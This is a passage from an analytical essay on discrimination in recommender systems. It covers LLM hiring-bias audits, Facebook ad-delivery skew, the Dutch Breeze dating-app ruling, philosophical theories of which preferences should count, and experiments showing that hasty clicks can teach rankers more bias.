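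The direction of the bias is also hard to establish. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits that used names. In one, a language model's advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, and Black women most of all. In another, which used over 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured names that sounded white and female. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that changing the cue for the same group, such as a name, could change both the size and the direction of the apparent bias.

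The same review describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their plan in advance and compared applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking for a rating instead of a ranking affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did. A language model can favour one group without learning from anyone's clicks, but an employer can't assume that a result for one model and prompt will hold for another.

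A language model's original objective, predicting text, also had little to do with hiring. The people who trained the model may never have considered how it would divide interviews between men and women. If an employer uses it to rank applicants and wants them treated equally, nothing in that objective ensures that they will be.

### Is every omission a misspecification?

Every objective omits most values. X's weighted sum has no term for equal exposure, but it also has none for good spelling or animal welfare. If omitting a value were enough to make an objective misspecified, every recommender would qualify, and the term could not distinguish faulty recommenders from sound ones. A critic could also apply it to any result they disliked by naming a value the result didn't serve.

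The definition avoids this by referring to what the designer wanted, but a critic can apply it only with some evidence of what that was. Ali and colleagues estimated that a country-music ad on Facebook reached an audience that was 80% white, while a hip-hop ad reached one that was 13% white. They suggest that Facebook's relevance system may have been working as intended, and they say that skew isn't necessarily wrong in itself. But a taxi company that has promised to recruit drivers of every background would have good reason to object to a similar skew in its job ads. The delivery system could work the same way in both cases, and only the company's promise would show that the objective had left out something the company wanted.

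The state agency's 50% target is about as good as such evidence gets, because it is a number and the agency adopted it for reasons unrelated to any argument about algorithms. The STEM website's ad settings are also good evidence, since the website asked Facebook to include both sexes.

However, Google and Facebook wrote the objectives that delivered the agency's and the website's ads, and an advertiser can only choose among the options the platform provides. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to balance the website's audience by running separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the ad because it did not allow advertisers to exclude either sex from a job ad, so this attempt to encode the website's value failed. The case shows that Facebook's objective was misspecified for the website's purposes, but not that Facebook itself wanted equal exposure.

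Facebook's ban is some evidence of what the company wanted, because it shows that Facebook had considered sex discrimination in job ads and banned one form of it. But the rule was about whom advertisers may exclude. Facebook could have sincerely supported it without considering how its own software chooses among the people who remain, or could have adopted it only to comply with the law.

A company's response to learning of a skew is often more informative. When the US housing department sued Facebook for discrimination in 2019, the company replied that the department had no evidence that Facebook's ad delivery system played a part. Ali and colleagues published such evidence the same year, and in February 2021 Imana, Korolova and Heidemann still found skew in the delivery of job ads. A system of that size may reasonably take two years to repair, or the delay may suggest that equal exposure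 mattered less to Facebook than other things. The published audits can't show which explanation is right, though internal documents might.

A drawback of requiring evidence is that a company is harder to accuse of misspecifying its objective if it never writes down a fairness target. Its silence protects it only from the charge that it failed by its own standard, though the test may seem to reward that silence. Like the indifferent designer, the company can still face legal or moral complaints.

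## Discriminatory preferences that users do hold

A recommender can be discriminatory even if its objective includes everything its designer wanted. The designer may have wanted only to give users what they want, and the system may have accurately learned preferences that are discriminatory. This is hard to call an optimisation failure. The Dutch dating app Breeze came close to this situation, and because the company reported itself, a public body had to consider how far an app may act on its users' preferences.

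### The Breeze case

Graduates of Delft University of Technology founded Breeze in 2020, and by the time of the case it had about 30,000 monthly active users. The app has no chat function. It shows each user a handful of profiles a day, and when two people like each other, it prompts them to arrange a date at a bar or similar venue. They pay for the match, and Breeze restricts cancellations. Breeze users can't keep rejecting suggestions until better ones appear, as they can on many other apps, so the algorithm that picks the day's profiles matters more.

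De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that Breeze's algorithm estimates a match percentage and favours profiles that score highly. It learns from profile text and past likes. It has no access to photographs, and Breeze neither asks users for their ethnicity nor lets them filter by it. The company said it didn't know exactly how the algorithm calculated the percentage.

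In a survey, some Breeze users said they weren't seeing enough ethnic diversity in their suggestions. When the company checked the app, it concluded that the algorithm was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. Its explanation was that most users were light-skinned and that people looking for a date often prefer their own ethnicity.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if both groups had equally strong preferences. Suppose that 90% of users are light-skinned, and that everyone likes 20% of the profiles they see from their own group and 10% of those from the other. A match needs a like from each side, so the chance of a match is 4% within a group and 1% across groups. If the app shows profiles to random users, a light-skinned person's profile leads to a match 3.7% of the time and a dark-skinned person's 1.3%. Dark-skinned users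 do worse because fewer people belong to their group, even though nobody prefers light skin as such. An app that favours profiles with a high average match rate will then show their profiles less often.

Real preferences may be less symmetrical. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite European research by Potârcă and Mills, who found that dark-skinned people were more likely to express a preference for light-skinned people than for other ethnicities outside their own.

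Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses possible discrimination and gives advisory opinions, whether it could legally adapt the algorithm to promote diversity and how far it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match. Thomas Crul, the company's matchmaking researcher, feared that a correction might itself count as unlawful preferential treatment, according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*.

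The Institute replied on 6 September 2023, in opinion 2023-82. It accepted that users are free to prefer dates of a certain ethnicity, but reasoned that Breeze may not amplify those preferences. Breeze provides a service, and Dutch law forbids businesses from discriminating in access to services. The Institute read "access" broadly, so that a service which works less well for one group gives that group less access. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity. It did find indirect discrimination, because the algorithm, though it looked neutral, showed dark-skinned users less often.

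Breeze had not justified the effect, so the Institute concluded that the company was allowed, and in fact required, to adapt the algorithm. The Institute did not regard this as preferential treatment, because dark-skinned users would appear only as often as other users.

The opinion is not fully conclusive, because the Institute accepted Breeze's account of its own algorithm without any statistics and did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have been able to justify it.

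They also point out that the opinion leaves unclear whether an app may reproduce its users' preferences without amplifying them. In the invented example, a random user likes 19% of light-skinned profiles and 11% of dark-skinned ones. If the app gave each group exposure in proportion to those likes, a dark-skinned user would get 58% as many views as a light-skinned one. The Institute's remark about amplification seems to permit this, because the app would pass on its users' prejudices without adding to them, but its answer on preferential treatment seems to require equal exposure.

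Equal exposure isn't a complete answer either. An app could give everyone the same number of views on average while showing light-skinned users only to each other and dark-skinned users only to each other. The users who asked Breeze for more diversity would then have even more reason to complain.

In the conference talk *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*, given a year after the opinion, Crul (2024) described how the company was seeking expert advice and trying to audit the system without breaking privacy law.

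### Preferences without a ranking algorithm

Breeze assumed that its users preferred their own ethnicity. *What Makes You Click?* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) provides better evidence for such preferences. It studied users of an American dating site in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003. Users typically searched by age range and location, received a list of short profiles, opened the ones that interested them, and decided whether to send an e-mail.

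The researchers analysed nearly 800,000 of these decisions by 3,702 heterosexual men and 2,783 heterosexual women. They assumed that a user writes to someone when the expected value of a match exceeds a personal threshold, and they estimated how each of the other person's traits changed the chance of an e-mail. They controlled for income, education, height and many other traits, including looks, which student volunteers rated from the photographs. Because they counted only decisions about profiles the user had opened, a person's low position in the list can't explain why the user didn't write.

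A typical man who viewed the profile of a typical woman of his own ethnicity wrote to her 18.7% of the time. For a white man, the chance was about 10 percentage points lower if the woman was black and otherwise similar. A typical woman who viewed the profile of a typical man of her own ethnicity wrote to him 15.5% of the time, and for a white woman the chance was about 12 points lower if the man was Asian and otherwise similar. Of the 31 estimated effects of a difference in ethnicity, 30 were negative, though many of those for non-white users were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

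The researchers tested whether users avoided people of other ethnicities only because they expected no reply. They estimated each person's chance of getting a reply and found no sign that a low chance discouraged users from writing. The estimated preferences hardly changed in this test. In *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, the same researchers used estimated preferences to predict who would pair up with whom, and found that preferences alone could produce sorting like that seen in marriages.

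The study is old, and the site's design may have drawn users' attention to race, because profiles stated a person's ethnicity and whether they were open to dating someone of a different background. But the study is good evidence that people can act on same-race preferences that they did not learn from a personalised ranking.

### How design shapes a preference

Even so, a platform's design can affect how strongly people act on these preferences. In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) reviewed the features of popular American dating and hookup apps and argued that better design could change patterns of discrimination without taking away users' freedom to choose. Lefkowitz (2018) reports that their proposals include letting people describe themselves by categories other than race, posting messages that encourage inclusion, and writing algorithms that don't discriminate. Jevan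 Hutson, the lead author, told Lefkowitz that serendipity is lost when people can filter other people out.

Some apps already use design this way to counter other kinds of stigma. DaddyHunt teaches users about the stigma of HIV and offers a badge for people who are open to dating someone of any HIV status. Hutson (2019), in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias*, says that such features make apps more inclusive without limiting anyone's choices.

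In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos used a simulated dating website to test how design affects users' choices. When the site used swiping and match scores, participants' choices were racially biased even when they said they hadn't considered race. The bias fell significantly when the researchers changed the order in which participants saw the information. Some of what looks like users' taste may therefore come from the interface, and some may not be what they would want on reflection.

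But redesign may not remove the preference entirely. Whatever the interface, some people would still prefer people of their own ethnicity after thinking it over. Do a recommender's designers owe it to these users to act on that preference?

### Do all preferences count?

Equality is a respectable reason to serve preferences without judging them. A platform that tries to satisfy its users as far as possible, and gives each user's wishes the same weight, doesn't favor anyone's taste for being refined or conventional. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that this same appeal to equality gives a reason to ignore some preferences.

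In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, which are about what others should have. If a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, a swimmer's vote for the pool expresses a personal preference. A non-swimmer who votes for it because athletes deserve support more than actors expresses an external one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

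1. Adding up preferences is attractive because it treats people as equals.
2. If the sum includes external preferences, what a person gets depends partly on how much others respect or despise them.
3. A procedure that gives people less because others despise them does not treat them as equals.
4. The sum should therefore leave external preferences out.

Dworkin also called this double counting, since the swimmers' wishes count once through their own votes and again through their admirers'. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that each voter still has only one vote, and that leaving some votes out would count those voters too little. The objection weakens the charge of double counting but doesn't refute the second premise, since a group that others despise will still get less for that reason.

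The distinction is hard to apply to dating, because a preference about whom to date seems personal. Dworkin considered a similar case, a white law student who wants white classmates. He called this preference personal but "parasitic" on external ones, because the student would seldom have it without racist convictions or contempt for black people. By this test, two users with identical likes can have different claims, depending on their reasons. A Breeze user who likes mostly light-skinned people may feel contempt for everyone else, or may be drawn to people who resemble their first love.

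John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference-based utilitarianism, also excluded some preferences because of their motives. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he based concern for others' preferences on general goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards one person gives no reason to help that person hurt another, so he gave no weight to preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. This rule excludes a user's spiteful wish to keep an ethnic group off the app, but it doesn't cover most of the behaviour in the dating study. A white man who writes to white women need not wish black women any harm, even though their loss may be just as large as if he did.

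The political theorist Robert Goodin, in "Laundering Preferences" (1986), asked at what stage a decision procedure should deal with objectionable preferences. An output filter counts every preference but blocks certain results, as a constitutional right does. An input filter excludes some preferences from the count. Goodin defended input filters partly on the ground that people have many preferences, including some about which of their own desires should govern public decisions. Ignoring one preference may therefore respect another. For example, a user who clicks mostly on white faces may also want not to have that tendency.

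Breeze can meet the Institute's demand for equal exposure with an output filter, which doesn't require knowing why one user liked another. An input filter would have to separate objectionable likes from innocent ones, and Breeze has no record of users' reasons.

The economist Gary Becker had a different purpose. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), he treated prejudice as a taste and asked what it does to markets. A customer with a taste for discrimination acts as though a seller from the disliked group charged more:

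perceived price = p × (1 + d)

Here p is the actual price, and d measures the strength of the customer's taste for discrimination, which is zero if the customer is unprejudiced. Becker's theory doesn't exclude discriminatory tastes on moral grounds, and an economist who measures welfare by willingness to pay will count them like any other taste.

Becker's account also suggests that competition won't remove discrimination that comes from customers. If an employer refuses to hire good workers out of prejudice, rivals can hire them cheaply and make more profit. But when the customers are prejudiced, a firm that ignores their prejudice may lose sales. A recommender that accurately learns its customers' tastes can pass on a prejudice even if nobody at the company shares it, and the company may lose money if it prevents this.

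### A freelancer, a novel and a date

These theories differ most clearly over particular choices. Suppose a client wants a logo and chooses from a list of freelance designers they will never meet. The client avoids designers with African names, and the platform learns to rank those designers lower.

The client's personal interest is in a good logo at a fair price. If two designers would do equally good work, the remaining preference is about who should get the money, which is close to what Dworkin meant by an external preference. The client may instead believe that the work will be worse, but Harsanyi also set aside preferences that rest on factual mistakes. Goodin's argument may apply if the client is hiring for a company that has promised equal treatment, since the client probably has some commitment to that promise. If d is 0.2, a designer who charges $50 an hour seems to the client to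 cost $60, and would have to charge about $42 to compete with an equally good rival at $50. Serving the client's preference passes that loss on to the designer. An exception is a women's refuge that wants a female counsellor, because the counsellor's sex can affect how well the service works.

The reader of novels has a better claim. Suppose nine out of ten novels she finishes are by men. She may like naval adventures, which men write more often, or a style she associates with certain authors. Reading for pleasure is a very clear case of a personal preference in Dworkin's sense, and nothing suggests malice. It would be different if she enjoyed a book until she learned that a woman wrote it, because then her preference would be about the author rather than the text. In Becker's terms, she would act as if the same novel cost more with a woman's name on the cover.

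Even a legitimate taste doesn't entitle this reader to a list with no women writers on it. A bookseller can add one novel by a woman to a page of ten, and the reader needs only a few seconds to look at it. One reader's list does very little harm to women writers, but the total harm may be large when millions of readers receive similar lists. The bookseller can therefore have a reason to vary the list even though the reader has done nothing wrong.

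A dating filter is the hardest of the three cases because the user is choosing a person, not a product that person provides. A user who excludes every ethnicity but one may do so out of contempt, a preference Dworkin and Harsanyi would both disregard. But a member of a small minority may use the same filter to find a partner who speaks the same language or has faced the same insults, and a platform can't offer it to one user without offering it to the other. The filter also makes exclusion easier. Without it, users would have to see people before rejecting them, and might occasionally like someone they would have filtered out.

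### Racial preferences in dating

In "Why Yellow Fever Isn't Flattering" (2016), the philosopher Robin Zheng rejects a common defense of racial preferences in dating, which she calls the "mere preferences" argument. According to this argument, there is nothing wrong with preferring red hair or blue eyes, and a preference for features associated with a race is the same kind of preference, so there is nothing wrong with that either.

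Zheng objects to men's racial fetishes for Asian women because of their effects, so she does not need to show that the preference began in prejudice. Asian women may wonder whether a partner is attracted to them or to their race, and may feel interchangeable with other Asian women. Redheads do not generally face the same doubts, because hair colour has not had the social meaning that race has. A racial fetish is therefore not comparable to a taste for red hair, even if it arose just as innocently.

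Her argument also shows a limit of using exposure to measure discrimination. A recommender that learned this taste would show Asian women more often, which might bring them plenty of matches but leave them worse off. An audit that looked only for groups with too few views would not detect this harm.

In "Sexual Racism" (2015), the political theorist Sonu Bedi argues that the opportunity for intimacy is an important good, and that racial preferences are unjust when they reinforce an existing racial hierarchy or stereotypes. This condition distinguishes a black user's preference for black partners from a general preference for white ones. Bedi's argument doesn't require anyone to distribute affection, because a platform or a government can improve people's chances to meet without assigning anyone a partner. It is therefore compatible with a critic's view that a just society distributes jobs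 and votes but should not distribute affection.

Zheng and Bedi, unlike Dworkin and Harsanyi, focus on effects and patterns, which a platform can investigate without knowing its users' motives. Their arguments also explain how one person's choice can be blameless and still add to an injustice when many people make the same choice.

### The case for leaving taste alone

There are good reasons to be wary of correcting people's preferences, especially in love. Consent would mean little if people needed an acceptable reason to say no. Many people also regard romantic and sexual choices as too personal for platforms to influence, according to a summary of a dating app study in Global Dating Insights' *From Academia*.

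Changing the ranking does not take away users' right to refuse a match, but on an app like Breeze, which shows only a handful of profiles a day, a suggestion the user doesn't want displaces one they might want. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that users may have to wait longer for a match, and may leave if they wait too long. In the invented example, equal exposure wouldn't give dark-skinned users equal success. They would still get 1.3 matches per hundred views, compared with 3.7 for light-skinned users, and many of their extra views would come from people who turn them down. Some might prefer fewer views if those came from people more likely to say yes.

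The charge of paternalism applies to some arguments for intervention but not others. Hutson's remark about serendipity suggests that users would be better off if they met people they would have filtered out. That may be true, but acting on it requires a company to judge what is good for its users. A company that changes its app's ranking to give dark-skinned users a fair chance is acting for the sake of other people, which isn't paternalism, though it may still be an imposition.

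A common reply is that there is no untouched preference for the platform to leave alone. The study summarised in *From Academia* calls it a "fundamental misapprehension" to think that desires exist independently of design and culture. The reply is right that a platform can't avoid having some influence, since it must put someone at the top of the list, but this doesn't show that it has the authority to decide which tastes its users should have. App owners who think interfaith relationships are a mistake could use the same reasoning to discourage them.

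Hutson writes that platforms cannot stay neutral and should "embrace this task". But the founders of Breeze have no public mandate, and few people join a dating app for moral instruction. A company needs considerable authority to tell people whom to desire, but much less to leave out a race filter. A bookshop that doesn't shelve novels by the author's ethnicity isn't correcting its customers. When a company changes its ranking, a public rule can supply some of the authority it lacks. Breeze had the Institute's opinion, and some of its users had asked for more diversity.

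### Where the fault lies

The Breeze case probably combined a real preference with amplification by the app. A hypothetical dating app would isolate the preference if it gave each group exposure in exact proportion to users' choices under neutral exposure, and if users stood by those choices on reflection. If dark-skinned users still received less exposure than fairness requires, the whole gap would come from what other users want.

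This app's learning has not failed, and its objective isn't misspecified if its designers wanted only to satisfy their users. Breeze, by contrast, wanted a more diverse user base, so an objective that made that harder to achieve left out something the company cared about, even if it served most users well.

If a company aims only to satisfy its users, the objection has to be to that aim. Users' preferences can be a good reason to recommend one person over another, and they are a stronger reason in dating than in hiring a designer. The fault, if there is one, is in treating users' satisfaction as all that matters, when the people being ranked also have a stake in who gets seen.

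## Behaviour that misreports what users want

A dating app that serves preferences its users stand by at least gives them what they want. But most recommenders infer preferences from behaviour, and people sometimes act in haste or out of habit, making choices they would later take back. If hasty choices are more prejudiced than careful ones, a recommender that learns from them could discriminate more than its users want.

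### What a click is evidence of

Suppose a recruiter opens mostly men's profiles but says in a survey that she would like to see as many women as men. Her clicks and her answer are both expressed preferences, and her considered preference may match either or neither.

Economists call inferring what people want from what they choose *revealed preference*, an idea that goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. It assumes that choices reflect wants, but a choice also depends on what was on offer and how much attention the person paid. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that the available options restrict what a user can do, as a list of mostly men did for Burke's recruiter. Asking people what they want has its own faults, because they may report their preferences inaccurately and the wording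 of a question can sway the answer.

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Ashton and Franklin call *meta-preferences*. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise but wish they liked it. A recruiter who clicks mostly on male candidates may approve of the habit or be ashamed of it.

Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, according to Ashton and Franklin. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. This makes meta-preferences a promising guide to considered preferences. The guide is imperfect because a person with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it.

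Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a demanding standard, the choice people would make if they applied their most considered judgment to all the information available at the time. Researchers can try to get closer to that choice by letting people revise their decisions. In a survey reported in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 596 Cornell students made hypothetical retirement investments. The researchers then showed them which choices conflicted with standard axioms of rational choice and let them choose again. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all the axioms better.

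This procedure can only find inconsistencies, so a recruiter who consistently prefers men to equally qualified women would have nothing to revise.

### When more engagement makes users worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that treats use as a sign of satisfaction. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misunderstanding them rather than from greed.

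Their opening example is a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it somewhere else. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the researchers take the reflective self's preferences to be the user's actual ones. The user goes through posts or videos one at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self until that self has had enough, and after each item it wants more with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self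 decides.

A user who starts a session therefore sees 1/(1 − q) items that the reflective self wants, on average, followed by p/(1 − p) that it doesn't. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The platform can measure session length but not the benefit. The table shows four versions of a feed, with invented values v = 2 and W = 1.

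| Version of the feed | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More worth seeing | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from six items to nine, but one raises the user's benefit from 4 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. These two would score the same in an experiment that compared versions by session length. Nobody would use the last version for long, because the reflective self also decides whether to open the feed, and it expects to lose by doing so. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". If a platform gradually made its feed harder to put down, sessions would grow longer until users suddenly left.

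Whether more engagement is good for users depends on what produced it. If a platform wants happy users but trains its recommender to lengthen sessions, the recommender's objective is misspecified.

### A bias that grows with haste

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is about how much people consume, not whom they favour. Mullainathan later applied similar reasoning to prejudice with other researchers. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, start from psychological research which suggests that people rely more on stereotypes when they decide quickly. They write the probability that a user clicks on an item as

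P(click) = f(u × (1 − b × g)), where f(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

Here u is how much the user values the item, and g is 1 if the item comes from an *out-group* (a group the user doesn't belong to) and 0 otherwise. The bias b discounts the value of out-group items, and it is larger when the user decides quickly.

Suppose u is 2 for two posts, one from each group. The user clicks on the own-group post 88% of the time. They click on the out-group post 86% of the time if they decide carefully (b = 0.1) and 77% if they decide hastily (b = 0.4). The user values the posts equally, but a system that ranks by clicks will put the own-group post first, and it will learn a larger gap from hasty clicks. Careful decisions can be prejudiced too, since b may be above zero even when people take their time.

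The formula is best read as a sketch. When u is negative, the discount moves the value towards zero and makes a click on an out-group item *more* likely. In this formula, u is negative when the click rate is below 50%, and most real click rates are far below that. But the general prediction doesn't depend on this formula, and the researchers tested it directly.

### The film experiments

Agan and colleagues recruited 981 people online and asked them to help build a film recommender. Participants browsed 42 films in random order, three at a time, and picked four. They knew they would receive a link to watch one of their choices, which gave them some reason to pick films they wanted to see. Each film came with a real review, but the researchers randomly assigned each reviewer a name that suggested a particular race and gender. They counted a reviewer as own-group if the race or gender matched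 the participant's.

About half the participants had five minutes, which the instructions described as "not much time", and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a less stressful clock.

The unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its reviewer was from their own group, and the hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. Whether or not they were hurried, their chance of choosing a film with an out-group reviewer was about 18%. The paper's regressions give slightly different estimates, 0.9 and 3.0 points. The preference was clearly distinguishable from zero only under time pressure.

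The films appeared in random order, so exposure was close to neutral and the additional bias under time pressure came from the participants. If unhurried choices are a fair approximation of considered ones, the difference between the conditions estimates misreporting, which is U − C in the earlier accounting. The approximation is rough, because participants given 15 minutes used less than six on average, while the hurried participants used nearly four.

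The researchers then trained one ranking model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. Both models could use the participant's and reviewer's race and gender, along with facts such as the film's rating and whether it belonged to the participant's favourite genre. The researchers tested both models on the same participants, whose choices were not in the training data. The model trained on unhurried choices placed own-group films about 1 slot higher than out-group films, and the model trained on hurried choices placed them 2.7 slots higher.

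In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the own-group advantage was 0.8 points for unhurried participants and 0.5 points for hurried ones. Neither differed significantly from zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an advantage of about 2 points in either condition. Yet the models trained on these choices again favoured own-group films, by 1.9 slots for the unhurried data and 3.3 for the hurried data.

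### How averaging reveals a small bias

A ranker can show a clear bias that is hard to detect in the choices it learned from, because it sorts by average rates while each person's choice is mostly noise. For example, people might choose one of two equally good films 14% of the time and the other 13% of the time, because the first film's reviewer is from their own group. Someone who considers both films then has a 12.2% chance of picking only the own-group film and an 11.2% chance of picking only the other. The rest of the time they pick both or, more often, neither. A researcher would need data from many people to detect the difference, but a ranker that has estimated the two rates correctly will put the own-group film first every time.

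Averaging also makes a bias easier to detect statistically. Agan and colleagues simulated data in which own-group items had a true advantage of one percentage point. With 500 observations, a test on the raw click rates gave an average p-value of 0.12, which researchers would not usually call significant. The same test on a model's predictions gave 0.015, because the predictions leave out the variation that the model can't explain.

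A ranker treats items with the same recorded features alike, so if users are biased against some out-group posts, it may also rank others lower that nobody was biased against. The ranker also pools data from many users, so one person's prejudice can affect the list that someone else receives.

Through the same averaging, a model can pick up a chance difference in its training data and apply it consistently, and a test on its predictions will then find a significant gap. Such a test shows that this model ranks the groups differently, which matters to the people it ranks, but it is weaker evidence that the people who supplied the data were biased. In the second experiment, the hurried men showed a slightly smaller own-group preference than the unhurried men, but the model trained on the hurried men's choices had the larger gap. That model may have found a real pattern among some of the participants,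 or it may have fitted noise.

In a third experiment, the researchers had 757 white men choose films under time pressure. Some saw the films in random order, and the others saw them ranked by the model trained on the hurried choices from the second experiment. The own-group advantage was just under 1 point with the random order and about 4 points with the model's order. People tend to start at the top of a list, so the order probably explains much of this increase. But the instructions also told the men who saw the model's order that the films were ranked by what the researchers thought they would like most, which may have made them trust the top of the list. A platform that retrained its model on such choices could make the skew worse.

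The evidence that haste increases bias therefore rests mainly on the first experiment. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a trial registration with the same title as the working paper, sets out a larger test with 3,200 white men. The hurried participants get five minutes in one comparison and one minute in another, because the researchers don't know how much pressure makes people choose automatically. They expected to be able to detect an effect of 2.1 points, about the size found in the first experiment. The registration includes no results.

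### News Feed and friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms in 2020 to see whether the same thing happens outside the lab. News Feed ranks posts, which people often scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people seem to choose more carefully. In a survey of 300 users, respondents reported deliberating more about friend suggestions than about posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index. If haste increases bias, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

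In the main study, 662 Americans shared their screens with an interviewer on a video call. They went through the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated the posts from people on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer recorded the apparent race of each person who had posted.

Among posts that a participant rated equally, those by people of the participant's own race appeared 1.19 slots higher. This is a small difference in a list of 60, but a post rated one standard deviation higher appeared only 1.69 slots higher, so the effect of sharing the participant's race was about 70% as large. The ratings themselves showed almost no preference for either group.

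The researchers also examined friend suggestions for 436 of the participants and found no detectable gap. They repeated the study with about 200 people in India, defining groups by religion. In News Feed, posts by people of the participant's own religion appeared 1.11 slots higher than other posts for which the participant stated an equal preference. The gap in friend suggestions was about 0.15 slots, though with so few participants the true gap could have been as large as 0.8.

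The two algorithms differ in much more than the speed of the decisions they learn from. One ranks posts and the other ranks people, and they probably use different data. A post's place in the feed may also depend on how close the user is to the friend who posted it, which could favour own-group posts if people's closest friends tend to be of their own race. The researchers found that the gap remained among posts by people who weren't family, but friends can be close without being related.

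The questions also differed. For friend suggestions, participants rated how familiar each person was rather than how much they wanted to add them. Someone can know a colleague well without wanting to be friends, so a ranking that shows no bias between equally familiar people might still be biased between people the user equally wants to add.

The American participants were also unrepresentative of the US population. Their average age was 27, about two thirds were women, and about 40% were Asian. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the population, the News Feed gap stayed at 1.19 slots. But the estimate for friend suggestions became too imprecise to rule out a gap of the same size, so the contrast between the two algorithms became much less certain.

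Even if the News Feed gap is real, it can't all be attributed to hasty clicks. The study compared what people said they wanted with what Facebook showed them, not with what they would have clicked on if Facebook had shown the posts in random order. The system may therefore have added some of the 1.19-slot gap.

Another comparison in the study appears to show bias accumulating, but it is hard to interpret. Posts from the participant's own group made up 44.7% of the posts that participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of those they had recently reacted to or commented on. However, own-group posts made up 60.1% of all the posts from people in the study, which is higher than the first two percentages and almost the same as the third.

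A likely explanation is that the two lower percentages include posts from companies, which have no race, in the total. The paper's other figures imply that, among posts from people, about 63% of those in the first ten were own-group. By that measure, Facebook favoured own-group posts slightly, but participants did not favour them any further in their reactions. The rise from 44.7% to 59.9% may therefore be due more to company posts than to prejudice.

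### Were the participants being polite?

The News Feed result depends on participants' ratings being honest. They gave their ratings to an interviewer who could see their screens, and some may have overstated their interest in posts by people of another race. If so, Facebook may have correctly learned a biased preference that users hold but don't want to admit, and the error would be in their ratings.

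Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them about its purpose, none mentioned race. The researchers also argue that participants would have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group to conceal a preference. Finally, they see no obvious reason why politeness would affect ratings of posts but not ratings of friend suggestions.

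Participants didn't know the study's purpose, so deliberate concealment is unlikely. The argument about a running tally is weaker, because a person could be a little generous each time they rated a post by someone of another race. The comparison with friend suggestions doesn't help much either, because participants rated those on familiarity, and it isn't rude not to know someone. If politeness raised the ratings of out-group posts, News Feed would look biased and friend suggestions would not, which is what the researchers found.

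The film experiments mostly avoid this problem because they measured choices rather than opinions. But participants who had more time may still have noticed the names and chosen a more respectable set of films. People who choose slowly may be thinking more carefully or just worrying more about appearances, and the experiments can't distinguish the two.

Politeness is an even greater problem when people are asked directly about their meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether they agree. People can probably answer honestly about musicals, but a recruiter whose software asks whether she prefers male candidates has good reason to say no even if she does.

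### Political posts on Twitter

Evidence of a similar mismatch comes from political posts on Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) reports a preregistered randomised experiment that compared the tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with those users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The ranking appeared to amplify emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to an out-group, but users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

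This supports the claim that a system can increase engagement without showing people what they say they want. Chronological order is a useful baseline because it doesn't depend on predicted engagement. It isn't quite neutral, though, because it favours people who post often.

The study provides less evidence about discrimination in recommendations. A feed can carry more hostility towards a group without showing fewer posts by its members, and the experiment didn't test whether haste was the cause. The objection about politeness also applies, since some people may enjoy attacks on their opponents but not want to admit it.

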